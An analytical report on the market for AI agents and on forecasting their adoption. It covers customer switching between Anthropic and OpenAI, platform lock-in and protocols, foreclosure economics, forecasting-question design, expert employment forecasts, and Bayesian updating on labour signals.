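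Ramp also argued in January that Anthropic was not taking customers from OpenAI, because about 4% of each company's customers cancelled every month. Equal cancellation rates do not rule out switching. OpenAI had nearly twice as many customers, so its cancellations came to about 1.5% of all firms a month. Even if all of those firms had moved to Anthropic, they would have accounted for only about half of its 2.8-point gain that month. Most of Anthropic's customers (79%) were also paying OpenAI.

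By May, Ramp reported that 43% of Anthropic's customers had switched from another AI supplier. This fits the January findings if many came from suppliers other than OpenAI, or if switching increased in the spring, when OpenAI's share fell. Either way, customers were switching easily. If 4% of customers cancel each month, about 39% will cancel within a year.

### What ties a customer to a platform

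Changing the model behind an agent can take one line of text, but replacing the whole platform takes more work. To replace its platform, the invoice office would have to move several things.

- Data connections: the agent reads the order database, the warehouse log and the office mail, and each connection needs setting up and maintaining.
- Permissions: someone decided that the agent may prepare payments but not send them, and the company's auditors approved the arrangement.
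- Tested workflows: after months of corrections, the agent handles part-deliveries and duplicate invoices properly. A new one may make the old mistakes again.
- Bundling: the agent may be part of a larger software contract, so cancelling it would save little.

Suppose the office pays $4,000 a month and a rival offers the same service for $3,000. If moving costs $30,000 in staff time and testing, the $1,000 monthly saving would take 30 months to cover it. Few managers would switch, particularly if prices may change before then. If moving cost $5,000, the saving would cover it in five months.

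Bundling has so far won fewer customers for AI assistants than one might expect. Microsoft can easily reach the businesses that hold its 450 million paid seats for office software, but Besanson reports only 15 million paid seats for its Copilot assistant, about 3% of that total. Copilot's share of paying AI users fell from 18.8% in July 2025 to 11.5% in January 2026.

OpenRouter's data suggest that firms settle on a model for each job rather than for the whole company. Seven in ten accounts use models from at least two developers. But only 35.8% of applications used two or more models in April 2026, slightly fewer than in January 2025, and the typical application sent all its tokens to one model. A company might therefore use one model for invoices and another for programming, and count as multihoming even though replacing either would mean retesting the work.

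### What makes it easier to leave

Routing software sits between an application and the models, so a firm can change models without rewriting the application. Besanson names LangChain and LiteLLM as examples and expects such tools to lower switching costs. Paid routing services are still uncommon among ordinary businesses. Ramp found that 6.4% of its AI-buying customers used one in August 2026, a figure that excludes free routing software.

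Shared protocols reduce the work of rebuilding connections. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced, is a standard way for agents to connect to tools and data. If the warehouse log has an MCP connection, any agent that supports the protocol can use the log. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google created and gave to the nonprofit Linux Foundation, lets agents from different vendors find each other and pass on tasks. The office's agent could use A2A to request a corrected invoice from a supplier's agent.

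*Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (Dey and Viradecha, 2026) reports more than 110 million monthly downloads of MCP software and says that over 150 organisations support A2A, which reached version 1.0 in April 2026. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have built A2A into their cloud platforms. These figures show that suppliers accept the protocols, but not how many customers have used them to leave a supplier. The download count may also include repeated downloads by automated systems.

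The protocols leave some of the strongest ties to a platform in place. Dey and Viradecha describe the large cloud companies' identity systems for agents as proprietary, and there is no accepted way for an agent created on one platform to prove its identity and record on another. The office could keep its connection to the warehouse log but would still need new permissions and a new round of tests. Dey and Viradecha favour open, blockchain-based alternatives and focus on one of these, Agentverse, but in their own tests only 29 of its roughly 204 documented functions were fully operational with a standard login.

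Agents may eventually do much of the work of moving a company to a new system. A programming agent could rewrite the connections, run last year's invoices through the new system and list every difference for a clerk to check. This would lower the cost of testing, which routing software and protocols do little to reduce, but nobody has measured by how much.

### When a supplier competes with its customers

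Some companies sell access to a model and also sell agents that run on it. Suppose a small developer builds an invoice agent on a model whose owner has an invoice agent of its own. The owner could give the developer slower service, lower limits or fewer features, and some customers would move to the owner's product. Economists call this vertical foreclosure. Besanson models the choice with one owner and several identical rivals:

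Δq = (1/γ) × { α × m × S × [(1 − S) + s] − p × ρ × η / q }

- Δq is the gap between the quality of service the owner gives its own application and the quality it gives rivals.
- γ sets how fast the cost of providing quality rises.
- α is how much an application's quality depends on the model's service.
- m is the owner's profit margin on its own application.
- S is the market share of the owner's application and s is the share of each rival.
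- p is what rivals pay for access, ρ is the chance that a rival stays, η is how strongly that chance depends on quality, and q is the quality rivals receive.

The first term in the braces is what the owner gains from customers who move to its own product, and the second is the income it loses when rivals leave. With α = 0.8, m = 0.4, S = 0.5 and s = 0.02, the gain is about 0.083. With p = 0.15, ρ = 0.5, η = 0.5 and q = 0.8, the loss is about 0.047, so the owner gives its rivals worse service. If rivals were twice as ready to leave (η = 1), the loss would be about 0.094, and the owner would have no reason to treat them worse.

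A platform owner may treat rivals equally while they are deciding where to build, then lower their quality once moving would be expensive. Besanson shows that the owner can keep lowering it until rivals would do equally well by leaving. Shared protocols and routing software limit how far the owner can lower it.

A company can also foreclose competition by withholding its best model. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to about 12 partners, which excluded about 95% of its paying customers. Besanson accepts that safety can justify this, so limited access alone does not show that a company is trying to harm competitors.

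The model helps identify when foreclosure would be profitable, but there is no evidence yet that foreclosure is happening. Besanson found no public sign that Anthropic favours Claude Code over other programming tools built on its AI models. The assumption of a single owner also fits poorly with a market in which half of the two leaders' customers pay both. That assumption is more realistic for a product designed around one AI model's particular features.

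Besanson's estimates for individual companies are not usable as evidence. The paper reports a quality gap of 0.27 for Google, using α = 0.8, m = 0.4, γ = 1 and 20 rivals. With those values, the gain in the formula is at most about 0.084 for any market share, and the formula then subtracts a loss, so the gap cannot be 0.27. Direct tests would be more convincing, such as Besanson's proposal to compare the speed, limits and features that Claude Code gets with those available to outside developers.

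### Investments and competition inquiries

Companies can become closely tied without merging. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) extracted ties between about 9,700 organisations from more than 13,000 public documents. Most of these ties are partnerships, supply agreements and investments, so a forecaster who counted only acquisitions would miss most of the ways AI companies depend on each other.

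The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), a measure of market concentration, treats OpenAI and Anthropic as fully independent, although Microsoft has a stake in both. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI by April 2026, according to press reports that Cen and colleagues collected, and has agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. Reported investments can be far from final. In February 2026, one outlet described a letter of intent for Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, while another reported that a deal for about $20 billion was near.

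Cen and colleagues conclude that concentration in this network is rising even as more organisations join it. Their data support this only by some measures. The top 10% of organisations hold a larger share of ties than before, but concentration has fallen as measured by the HHI, which now implies a larger number of equal-sized organisations.

When many small companies enter, the top 10% of companies can hold a larger share of ties even as the equivalent number of equal-sized companies rises. Suppose ten companies have ten ties each, and 90 newcomers then arrive with one tie each, while the original ten gain none. The top 10% goes from one company with 10% of the ties to ten companies with 53%, and the equivalent number of equal-sized companies rises from 10 to 33.

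Competition authorities have paid most attention to models and their links to cloud companies. Akimitsu notes that Britain's main review, in 2023, covered models, and the Federal Trade Commission studied partnerships between cloud companies and model developers in 2025. Platforms that control an agent's permissions and connections have received less attention, although switching between them is harder than switching between models.

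### Shakeouts in earlier industries

New industries often attract many producers and then go through a shakeout, in which many of them leave. Michael Gort and Steven Klepper documented this pattern in *Time Paths in the Diffusion of Product Innovations* (1982), which tracked the number of producers of 46 new products. The number started small, rose as many producers entered, levelled off, fell as a large share left, and then became stable again.

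Klepper suggested in 1996 that markets consolidate because large firms gain more from cost-cutting projects. A project that cuts costs by 1% saves $10 million a year for a firm with costs of $1 billion, but only $100,000 for one with costs of $10 million. If the project costs $1 million a year, only the large firm saves more than it spends. Large firms therefore become steadily cheaper to run, prices fall, and smaller firms can no longer cover their costs.

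A shakeout can happen while demand is rising. The United States had hundreds of car makers in the early twentieth century, and most disappeared while car ownership was still growing quickly.

Some features of the model market fit Klepper's explanation. Training a model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars regardless of how many people use it, so a developer with more customers can spread that cost further. Du found that a model costing 1% more to train was priced only 0.43% higher, which is consistent with developers spreading the cost this way, but the estimate comes from just 18 models.

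Du cites Klepper's work when discussing the falling share of the four largest suppliers. But concentration falls while companies are entering a market, and a shakeout would reverse it. The number of frontier models released each year rose from 30 in 2022 to 168 in 2024, then barely changed in 2025, at 164. Entry may therefore be levelling off, but these are counts of models, not companies. Individual models also turn over much faster than their developers. Over 12 weeks, only 35% of the ten highest-earning models on OpenRouter stayed in the top ten, compared with 80% of the ten highest-earning developers.

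Open-weight models could make a shakeout less damaging for customers. If the developer of one closes, other companies can keep running it, although there may be nobody to improve it.

### Is consolidation a leading signal?

Consolidation has not predicted wider use of agents, because concentration did not move in a consistent direction before use increased. OpenRouter's weekly token count grew more than a thousandfold between January 2024 and April 2026, while the concentration index fell when measured in tokens and rose when measured in dollars. A forecaster could have chosen either measure afterwards to fit the growth in use.

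Consolidation is better treated as a coincident or lagging indicator of adoption than as a leading one. Anthropic's share of Ramp's customers tripled between October 2025 and August 2026, while agentic tokens were multiplying on OpenRouter, and better programming agents probably contributed to both. In Gort and Klepper's pattern, the shakeout comes even later, after a product already has many producers. There is no evidence that consolidation predicts employment.

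It can still help forecasters understand what kind of change is under way, provided they look at use and prices at the same time.

| Possible cause | Total use | Prices | What happens to customers of suppliers that close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents are becoming ordinary software | Rises | Fall for the same quality | Most move to another supplier |
| Capital is scarce | Rises or levels off | Rise as suppliers stop selling at a loss | Many move, but some cannot afford to |
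| Demand is failing | Falls | Fall as suppliers compete for remaining customers | Many stop using agents |

The evidence from autumn 2026 fits the first row best. Token use was rising, and Ramp reported in September that Anthropic and OpenAI had each announced several price cuts within a month. Cheaper models were driving the growth in volume, and the share of tokens going to the most advanced models had fallen from 53% to 45% in about a month. Kharazian told Fortune that tokens were starting to be priced more like a commodity, which suggests that the two leaders can't charge whatever they like.

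Competition may be weaker for the most advanced models. Du found that prices of cheap models halved about every 13 months, while prices of the most expensive models showed no clear downward trend. In early 2025, DeepSeek offered a reasoning model for 96% less than OpenAI's, and Du concludes that OpenAI's earlier price reflected market power rather than cost. This conclusion is too strong, because DeepSeek's design also needed much less computing power.

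Falling prices could still lead to the outcome in the second row. If lower prices leave developers unable to pay for training, weaker ones will need new investment, and some of those that cannot get it will close or sell themselves. Suppliers that close while their customer numbers are growing would suggest a shortage of capital rather than failing demand. Payment records could help distinguish the two by showing whether a closed supplier's customers start paying another one within a few months.

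## How forecasters turn these signals into predictions

Forecasters turn a broad claim about AI agents into a question they can forecast by naming a data source, a date and a threshold. The claim "AI agents will soon take over office work" is too vague, because in 2030 people could still disagree about whether it had happened. An invented example of a precise question is "Will the Bureau of Labor Statistics report at least 20% fewer bookkeeping clerks for May 2030 than for May 2025?" Forecasters can assign a probability to this question and check the answer against the published figures.

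The narrower question doesn't fully capture the original claim. It covers only one occupation, counts jobs lost for reasons unrelated to AI, and leaves out offices that kept every clerk but cut their hours. Tournaments therefore ask dozens of narrow questions about the same broad claim.

### An adoption question

In *What will be the overall artificial intelligence (AI) model adoption rate*, The Economist asked users of Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, what share of American businesses would be using AI in April 2026, according to the Ramp AI Index. Forecasters assigned probabilities totalling 100% to eleven possible ranges. Under the rules, the answer is the figure "as first reported", so later revisions by Ramp could not change it.

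Before the question closed, the crowd gave a 31% chance to a rate of 45–50% and a 25% chance to 50–55%, with a median just under 50%. It gave only a 2% chance to anything below 25%. But the answer would have fallen in that bottom range if The Economist had named the U.S. Census Bureau's survey as the source instead, since that survey measured between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026. The choice of source affected the answer more than anything firms did that year. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* also attributes most of the disagreement between adoption surveys to differences in measurement.

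A change in a survey's wording can also change the outcome of a forecasting question after people have made their forecasts. Suppose a tournament had asked in September 2025 whether the Census Bureau's AI adoption rate for businesses would reach 15% in any survey that year. According to the Economic Innovation Group, the rate had risen from 4.6% at the start of 2024 to 10%, or about a quarter of a percentage point a month. A careful forecaster would have put the chance close to zero. In November the Bureau broadened its survey question and the first result was 17.3%, so the answer would have been yes.

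The question's author could have written a rule for wording changes in advance. One option is to cancel the question, which wastes everyone's work. Another is to accept whatever the Bureau publishes, but then people are partly forecasting the Bureau's decisions. Nobody has a reliable factor for the option that sounds fairest, converting the new figure to the old wording. Even a small effect from the wording can decide a close question. In the first two surveys that asked about "Super Intelligence", the rate was 24.2% and then 25.0%, so a threshold of 25% would have given different answers.

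In the question *What will be the difference in the artificial intelligence (AI) model adoption*, Good Judgment Open also asked forecasters to predict the gap between OpenAI and Anthropic in Ramp's April 2026 data. OpenAI had led by 24 points a year earlier. At one point, forecasters gave Anthropic a 10.2% chance of finishing ahead, up from under 1% a month before. Anthropic finished ahead, 34.4% to 32.3%.

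One surprise does not make the crowd bad at forecasting, because events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. Judging forecasters takes many questions and a scoring rule. A common one, the Brier score, is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Low scores are better. Someone who believes an event has a 30% chance, and says so, can expect a score of

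0.3 × (1 − 0.3)² + 0.7 × (0 − 0.3)² = 0.21

Claiming 5% to look confident would raise the expected score to about 0.27. The rule therefore rewards people for stating what they actually believe.

### An employment question

Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, has asked whether employment in two American sectors (finance and insurance, and professional and technical services) will fall by more than 1% in any single month. A sudden collapse would meet this threshold, but displacement through unfilled vacancies might never meet it. If employment fell by 0.9% every month for a year, the answer would still be no, even though the sectors would have lost about 10% of their jobs.

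Metaculus also runs a tournament of 93 questions on automation and work. One is about how much the number of software developers in the United States will change by 2030 and 2035. The answer will be based on occupational data from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, so the definition of a developer matters as much as the wording of an AI survey.

Suppose there are 1,000 developers in 2025, and statisticians later create an occupation called "AI systems supervisor" and move 150 of them into it. Reported developer employment would fall by 15%, although nobody had lost a job. Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* guards against this by settling every occupational question with the 2025 classifications, converting later data back where necessary. The rule is sensible, but someone will still have to estimate how many people in the new classifications would have counted as developers under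 the old ones.

Timing is harder to fix. Each year's occupational figures combine six surveys from about three years, and the Bureau advises caution in using them to follow trends. As a simplified example, suppose developer employment stands at 100 in the first four surveys, then drops to 90 and 80. The average is

(4 × 100 + 90 + 80) / 6 = 95

If a forecaster correctly predicted a 20% fall, the question would still resolve at 5%. The Bureau's method is more complex than a plain average, but forecasters answering the 2030 question should expect the result to reflect only part of a late, sudden change.

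### What Metaculus forecasts for employment

Anyone can register and forecast on Metaculus, and no one bets money. The Hub publishes the median forecast, giving more weight to recent ones. Five professional forecasters also take part and must explain their reasoning. Metaculus selects them for their scores on at least 75 settled questions.

The table compares the Hub's median forecasts for total US employment, relative to 2025, with the Bureau of Labor Statistics' projection of about 3% growth over the next decade. The Bureau's column spreads that growth evenly over the years.

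| Year | Metaculus median | Bureau projection, spread evenly | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | +1% | +0.6% | +0.4 |
| 2030 | −0.5% | +1.5% | −2.0 |
| 2035 | −4% | +3% | −7.0 |

Seven percentage points of roughly 160 million payroll jobs is about 11 million jobs. Yet the two forecasts hardly differ for 2027, so healthy employment that year would not be evidence against the Metaculus forecast of a decline by 2035. One forecaster quoted on the Hub says the 2027 estimate follows the existing trend but slightly undershoots it. Another points out that the number of photographic process workers took five years to halve, from 2010 to 2015, even though digital cameras had made the job almost obsolete.

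Metaculus treats the Bureau's projection as a baseline with little or no AI. The projection already allows for an ageing population, so ageing is unlikely to explain the gap. A recession or a change in immigration could explain some of it, and Metaculus accepts that AI may not be the only cause. To separate the causes, it has asked forecasters what employment would be if AI stopped improving on standard tests, and if the economy kept growing. If the median for 2035 were +1% with AI at its 2026 level, about five of the seven points would reflect expected progress in AI. Metaculus has promised the comparison in a later update.

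The occupational forecasts differ from what exposure scores alone would suggest. Teachers score high on exposure, but forecasters expect only a mild decline because parents and schools will want a person in the classroom. Warehouse workers score low, but forecasters expect robots to replace more of them by 2035. The Hub's chart of the "most vulnerable" occupations needs more careful reading, because Metaculus picks the three groups with the lowest forecasts for 2035 and then averages those same forecasts. This selection creates part of the gap between them and the "least vulnerable" occupations.

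The Hub's biggest weakness is how far ahead it forecasts. Metaculus has a good record on shorter-term questions but no comparable record on decade-long employment forecasts, and it says that past performance is no guarantee here. The tournament will not pay its long-term prizes until 2036. The 2035 median is therefore more useful as a summary of informed opinion than as a basis for planning.

### Hours of work that involve AI

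The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy specialists. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median forecast among the panel's 339 experts is for generative AI to assist with 18% of US work hours in 2030, compared with a median of 10% among the public. Manifold's *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*, a small play-money market on the same question, quotes the panel's forecasts for earlier years as 4% for 2025 and 8% for 2027.

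The latest measured share is 6.3% for the second quarter of 2026, up from 4.1% in late 2024, according to the FRED Blog. At first sight, adoption is slightly ahead of the experts' forecasts.

The definitions match better than most in this field. The panel's question asks for the percentage of work hours that generative AI assists, according to a later edition of the St. Louis Fed study or a similar one, and the 6.3% comes from the same researchers. But panelists saw a baseline of 2% for 2024, the midpoint of an early estimate that VentureBeat's *Generative AI adoption surpasses early PC and internet usage, study finds* gives as 0.5–3.5%. The researchers later revised that range to 1.6–6.6%, which has a midpoint of 4.1%. On the revised estimate, the 2024 share had already reached the level that experts predicted for 2025.

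It is unclear what the experts would have forecast with the right baseline. If they were thinking about the level, their forecast would still be 18%. If they were thinking about growth, they expected a ninefold rise, which would take 4.1% to about 37%. Reaching 8% in 2027 would therefore be only weak evidence that the experts had been too cautious.

Recent growth is compatible with the 18%, but only on one view of how the trend will continue. The share rose by 2.2 points, or 54%, in about 18 months. By the end of 2030 there would be three more such periods:

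same number of points each time: 6.3 + 3 × 2.2 ≈ 13%

same percentage each time: 6.3 × 1.54³ ≈ 23%

The same two methods give 8.5% and 9.7% by the end of 2027, too close for a survey of this kind to distinguish. The share in 2028 or 2029 will be much more informative. Agents that work alone could also hold the measured share down.

Forecasts of the share of work hours that will involve AI in 2030 vary widely, which the averages don't show. A quarter of the experts expected more than 30%. Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index gives the experts' forecast as 80%, almost certainly by mistake.

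A separate LEAP question describes slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and asks what percentage of panelists will choose each description in 2030. A reader of *Introducing LEAP* objected that the answers may not be probabilities. Someone who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects a fifth of the panel to call it rapid, would answer 20% for rapid, and it would be wrong to report that as a 20% chance of rapid progress.

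### Agreement about AI, disagreement about its effects

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked five groups about the American economy: academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, the public and "superforecasters" (people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting contests). Everyone forecast the economy twice, first based on their own beliefs about AI and then assuming that AI reached a particular level by 2030.

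- In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day.
- In the moderate one, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and robots wash dishes as fast as people.
- In the rapid one, it surpasses all freelance programmers, customer service agents, paralegals and clerical workers, as cheaply and reliably as people do the work now.

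These scenarios describe what AI can do, whether or not firms use it. Economists gave the moderate scenario a 47% chance and the rapid one 14%, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study. The study surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public, and each group put the combined chance of the two scenarios between 55% and 62%.

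| | Annual GDP growth | Labour force participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Official and private baselines | 1.7–2.0% | 62.2% |
| Economists, all things considered | 2.5% | 58% |
| Economists, rapid scenario | 3.5% | 55% |

Participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, was 62.6% in 2025. Karger and colleagues attribute about half of its fall in the rapid scenario to AI, equivalent to around 10 million jobs. They describe the economists' overall forecasts as close to historical trends. That description fits GDP better than participation, because the economists' participation forecast of 58% for 2050 is four points below the Congressional Budget Office's projection.

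The most useful result for choosing signals is about why experts disagree. An expert's overall forecast combines two beliefs:

forecast = P(rapid) × outcome if rapid + P(not rapid) × outcome if not

Four hypothetical forecasters all expect 59% participation without rapid AI progress. The first two expect 55% with rapid progress, but one gives it a 10% chance and the other 30%. Their forecasts are 58.6% and 57.8%, less than a point apart. The other two both give rapid progress a 20% chance, but one expects 61% participation in that case and the other 46%. Their forecasts are 59.4% and 56.4%, three points apart, even though they agree on how likely rapid progress is.

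Karger and colleagues found that most of the disagreement among experts about the long-run economy comes from what they think highly capable AI would do to it. This contradicts a view that Karger and colleagues attribute to Cunningham (2025), that people disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve. In the rapid scenario, for example, the economists' 80% range for labor force participation was 45.5% to 61%.

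The result may be somewhat overstated. The scenarios stop in 2030 but the outcomes run to 2050, so disagreement about AI progress after 2030 could appear in the analysis as disagreement about economic effects.

Even so, it suggests that better test scores should change fewer minds than people assume. Suppose two economists both expect agents to be able to settle any invoice by 2028. One thinks offices will move their clerks to other work, and the other thinks they will stop hiring clerks. Hiring data from offices where agents already settle most invoices would help a great deal in resolving their disagreement, as would the share of agents' work that nobody checks. A longer time horizon on METR's chart would not help, because both economists already expect agents to be capable of the work.

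The panel's own forecasts offer some support. In spring 2026, its experts expected the longest time horizon at 80% reliability to rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Yet over the previous nine months of fast progress, experts had raised their estimate of AI's impact on society by 2040 only from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-level scale.

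### Checking a scenario against events

Some forecasters write a story instead of answering separate questions. *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and Lifland published with several co-authors in April 2025, describes AI progress from 2025 to 2027 and ends in superintelligence. A detailed story can sound convincing because its parts fit together, although every added detail makes the whole less likely. Testing the story requires matching each of its claims to a signal.

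The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) does much of this for the project's own forecast. The table adds a claim about jobs that the project had not yet graded.

| Claim in the scenario | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Personal-assistant agents appear in mid-2025 but struggle to find wide use | Product launches and usage | Correct, in the authors' view |
| Coding agents begin to transform programming in 2025 | Claude Code passed $500 million in annualised revenue by September | "Fairly accurate" |
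| The leading developer's annualised revenue reaches $18 billion | OpenAI's revenue | About $20 billion |
| A developer is worth $500 billion by June 2025 | OpenAI's valuation | Reached by October |
| A score of 85% on a leading programming test by mid-2025 | Best published score | 74.5% |
| AI takes some jobs in late 2026, and junior programmers struggle to find work | Payroll records and job postings | Not graded |

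Overall, the AI Futures Project found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. A pace of 50% would mean that events took twice as long as in the scenario. The qualitative grades deserve less trust, because the group graded its own scenario and claims such as "many companies find ways to fit AI agents into their workflows" would be hard to prove wrong.

The claim about jobs shows why a scenario needs thresholds. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab has found substantial employment declines among early-career software developers, which is consistent with the scenario. But young workers in exposed occupations were already losing ground before April 2025, so anyone could have predicted the same result by extending the trend, without a theory about agents. The scenario also says AI will create new jobs, so it is compatible with almost any total employment figure. A fairer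 test would have been a threshold set in advance, such as a 10% fall in the employment of developers aged 22–25 during 2026.

This scenario's forecasts of revenue and test scores missed in opposite directions, and so did those in a survey of forecasters about 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that respondents expected a score of 88% on the same programming test by the end of the year, but the actual score was 81%. They underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI developers by about half. Customers were evidently buying more than the test scores would have suggested, so a forecaster who uses capability to predict spending needs to allow for errors in both.

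The authors have since revised their forecasts, moving their expected dates later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved the median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. The hypothetical choice defines a level of capability and is not a prediction that any company will dismiss its engineers. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the forecasts slightly earlier again.

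### Twelve series for an economic transformation

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's Transformation Tracker monitors 12 series for signs of explosive growth in which machines no longer need human labour to produce more. This would be a much larger change than the spread of agents. In May 2026, two series showed strong evidence of such growth, three showed mild evidence and seven showed none. By July 1, two showed strong evidence, four showed mild evidence and six showed none, and the lab still saw no decisive evidence.

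Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) rates the evidence from each series by comparing its average for the latest year with simulations. The lab estimates the series' trend up to 2019, then simulates many versions of the years since in which the series only fluctuates around its 2010 level. The evidence is strong if the average is higher than at least 95% of the simulations, and mild if it is higher than 80% to 95% of them. An average in the lowest fifth of the simulations counts as contradictory evidence.

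The two series rated "strong", capital's share of national income and the share of software and research in businesses' fixed assets, are both continuing long upward trends. Because the lab compares them with their 2010 level, a share that had risen by half a point every year since the 1990s would now be eight points above the benchmark and could be rated "strong" without any recent change in its trend. The lab deliberately counts persistent trends as evidence, which is reasonable for a transformation that might take decades, but neither series can establish that AI agents caused any of the rise.

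Some mild ratings would also appear by chance. If all 12 series fluctuated around their 2010 levels, each would have a 20% chance of a mild or strong rating, so an average of 2.4 of the 12 would get one. The count of five in May is higher, but the series overlap, since several measure the stock of software and computing equipment.

Output, productivity and total energy use all remained neutral in July. A transformation should be easiest to see in these indicators, so this is good evidence that explosive growth had not begun. They are little help in judging whether agents are displacing clerks, which would be a far smaller change.

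### Updating on a signal

Forecasters can use Bayes' rule to work out how far a signal should change a forecast. The numbers in this example are invented. Fast diffusion means that agents handle at least a quarter of routine office work by the end of 2030 without a person approving each step, and slow diffusion means that they handle less. A forecaster starts with a 30% chance of fast diffusion, which is odds of 0.30 / 0.70, or about 0.43.

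new odds = old odds × P(signal if fast) / P(signal if slow)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. If offices whose agents settle most invoices hire a quarter fewer clerks, and the forecaster thinks this has a 60% chance under fast diffusion and a 15% chance under slow diffusion, then

new odds = 0.43 × 0.60 / 0.15 ≈ 1.71

Dividing the odds by one plus the odds turns them back into a probability, which here is 1.71 / 2.71 ≈ 63%. The next table applies each signal separately to the original 30%.

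| Signal | Chance if fast | Chance if slow | Likelihood ratio | New probability of fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token use doubles in a year | 95% | 85% | 1.12 | 32% |
| Those offices hire a quarter fewer clerks | 60% | 15% | 4.0 | 63% |
| No such fall in hiring | 40% | 85% | 0.47 | 17% |
| A survey's AI rate jumps because its wording changed | 100% | 100% | 1.0 | 30% |

The doubling of token use moves the forecast by only two points because the forecaster expected it whether diffusion was fast or slow. If use failed to double, the forecast would move more, because the likelihood ratio would be 0.05 / 0.15 and the chance of fast diffusion would drop to 12.5%. The hiring signal is useful whichever way it turns out, so it is worth paying to collect.

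Now suppose a second report appears, also showing that those offices hired fewer clerks, but using the same payroll records. A careless forecaster multiplies by four again, gets odds of 6.9 and announces an 87% chance of fast diffusion. The right question is how likely the second report was once the first had come out. If the answer is 95% under fast diffusion and 90% under slow diffusion, the extra likelihood ratio is only 1.06:

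1.71 × 0.95 / 0.90 ≈ 1.81

The probability rises from 63% to 64%. Two reports from independent records would justify a larger increase, but still less than a second factor of four if a general hiring slump could have produced both.

The Canaries study and the Canaries Dashboard are a real example of two sources that share evidence. Forecasts can also repeat evidence from other sources. Metaculus lists the Canaries study among the research behind its Hub, so a forecaster who has already accounted for the study should not treat the Hub's pessimistic forecasts for young graduates as fully independent evidence.

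The AI Futures Project faced the same problem when it graded *AI 2027*, because seven of the 15 measurable predictions were about computing power. Progress came out at 75% of the predicted pace when all 15 were weighted equally, but about 65% when predictions were first averaged within each category so that computing power counted only once.
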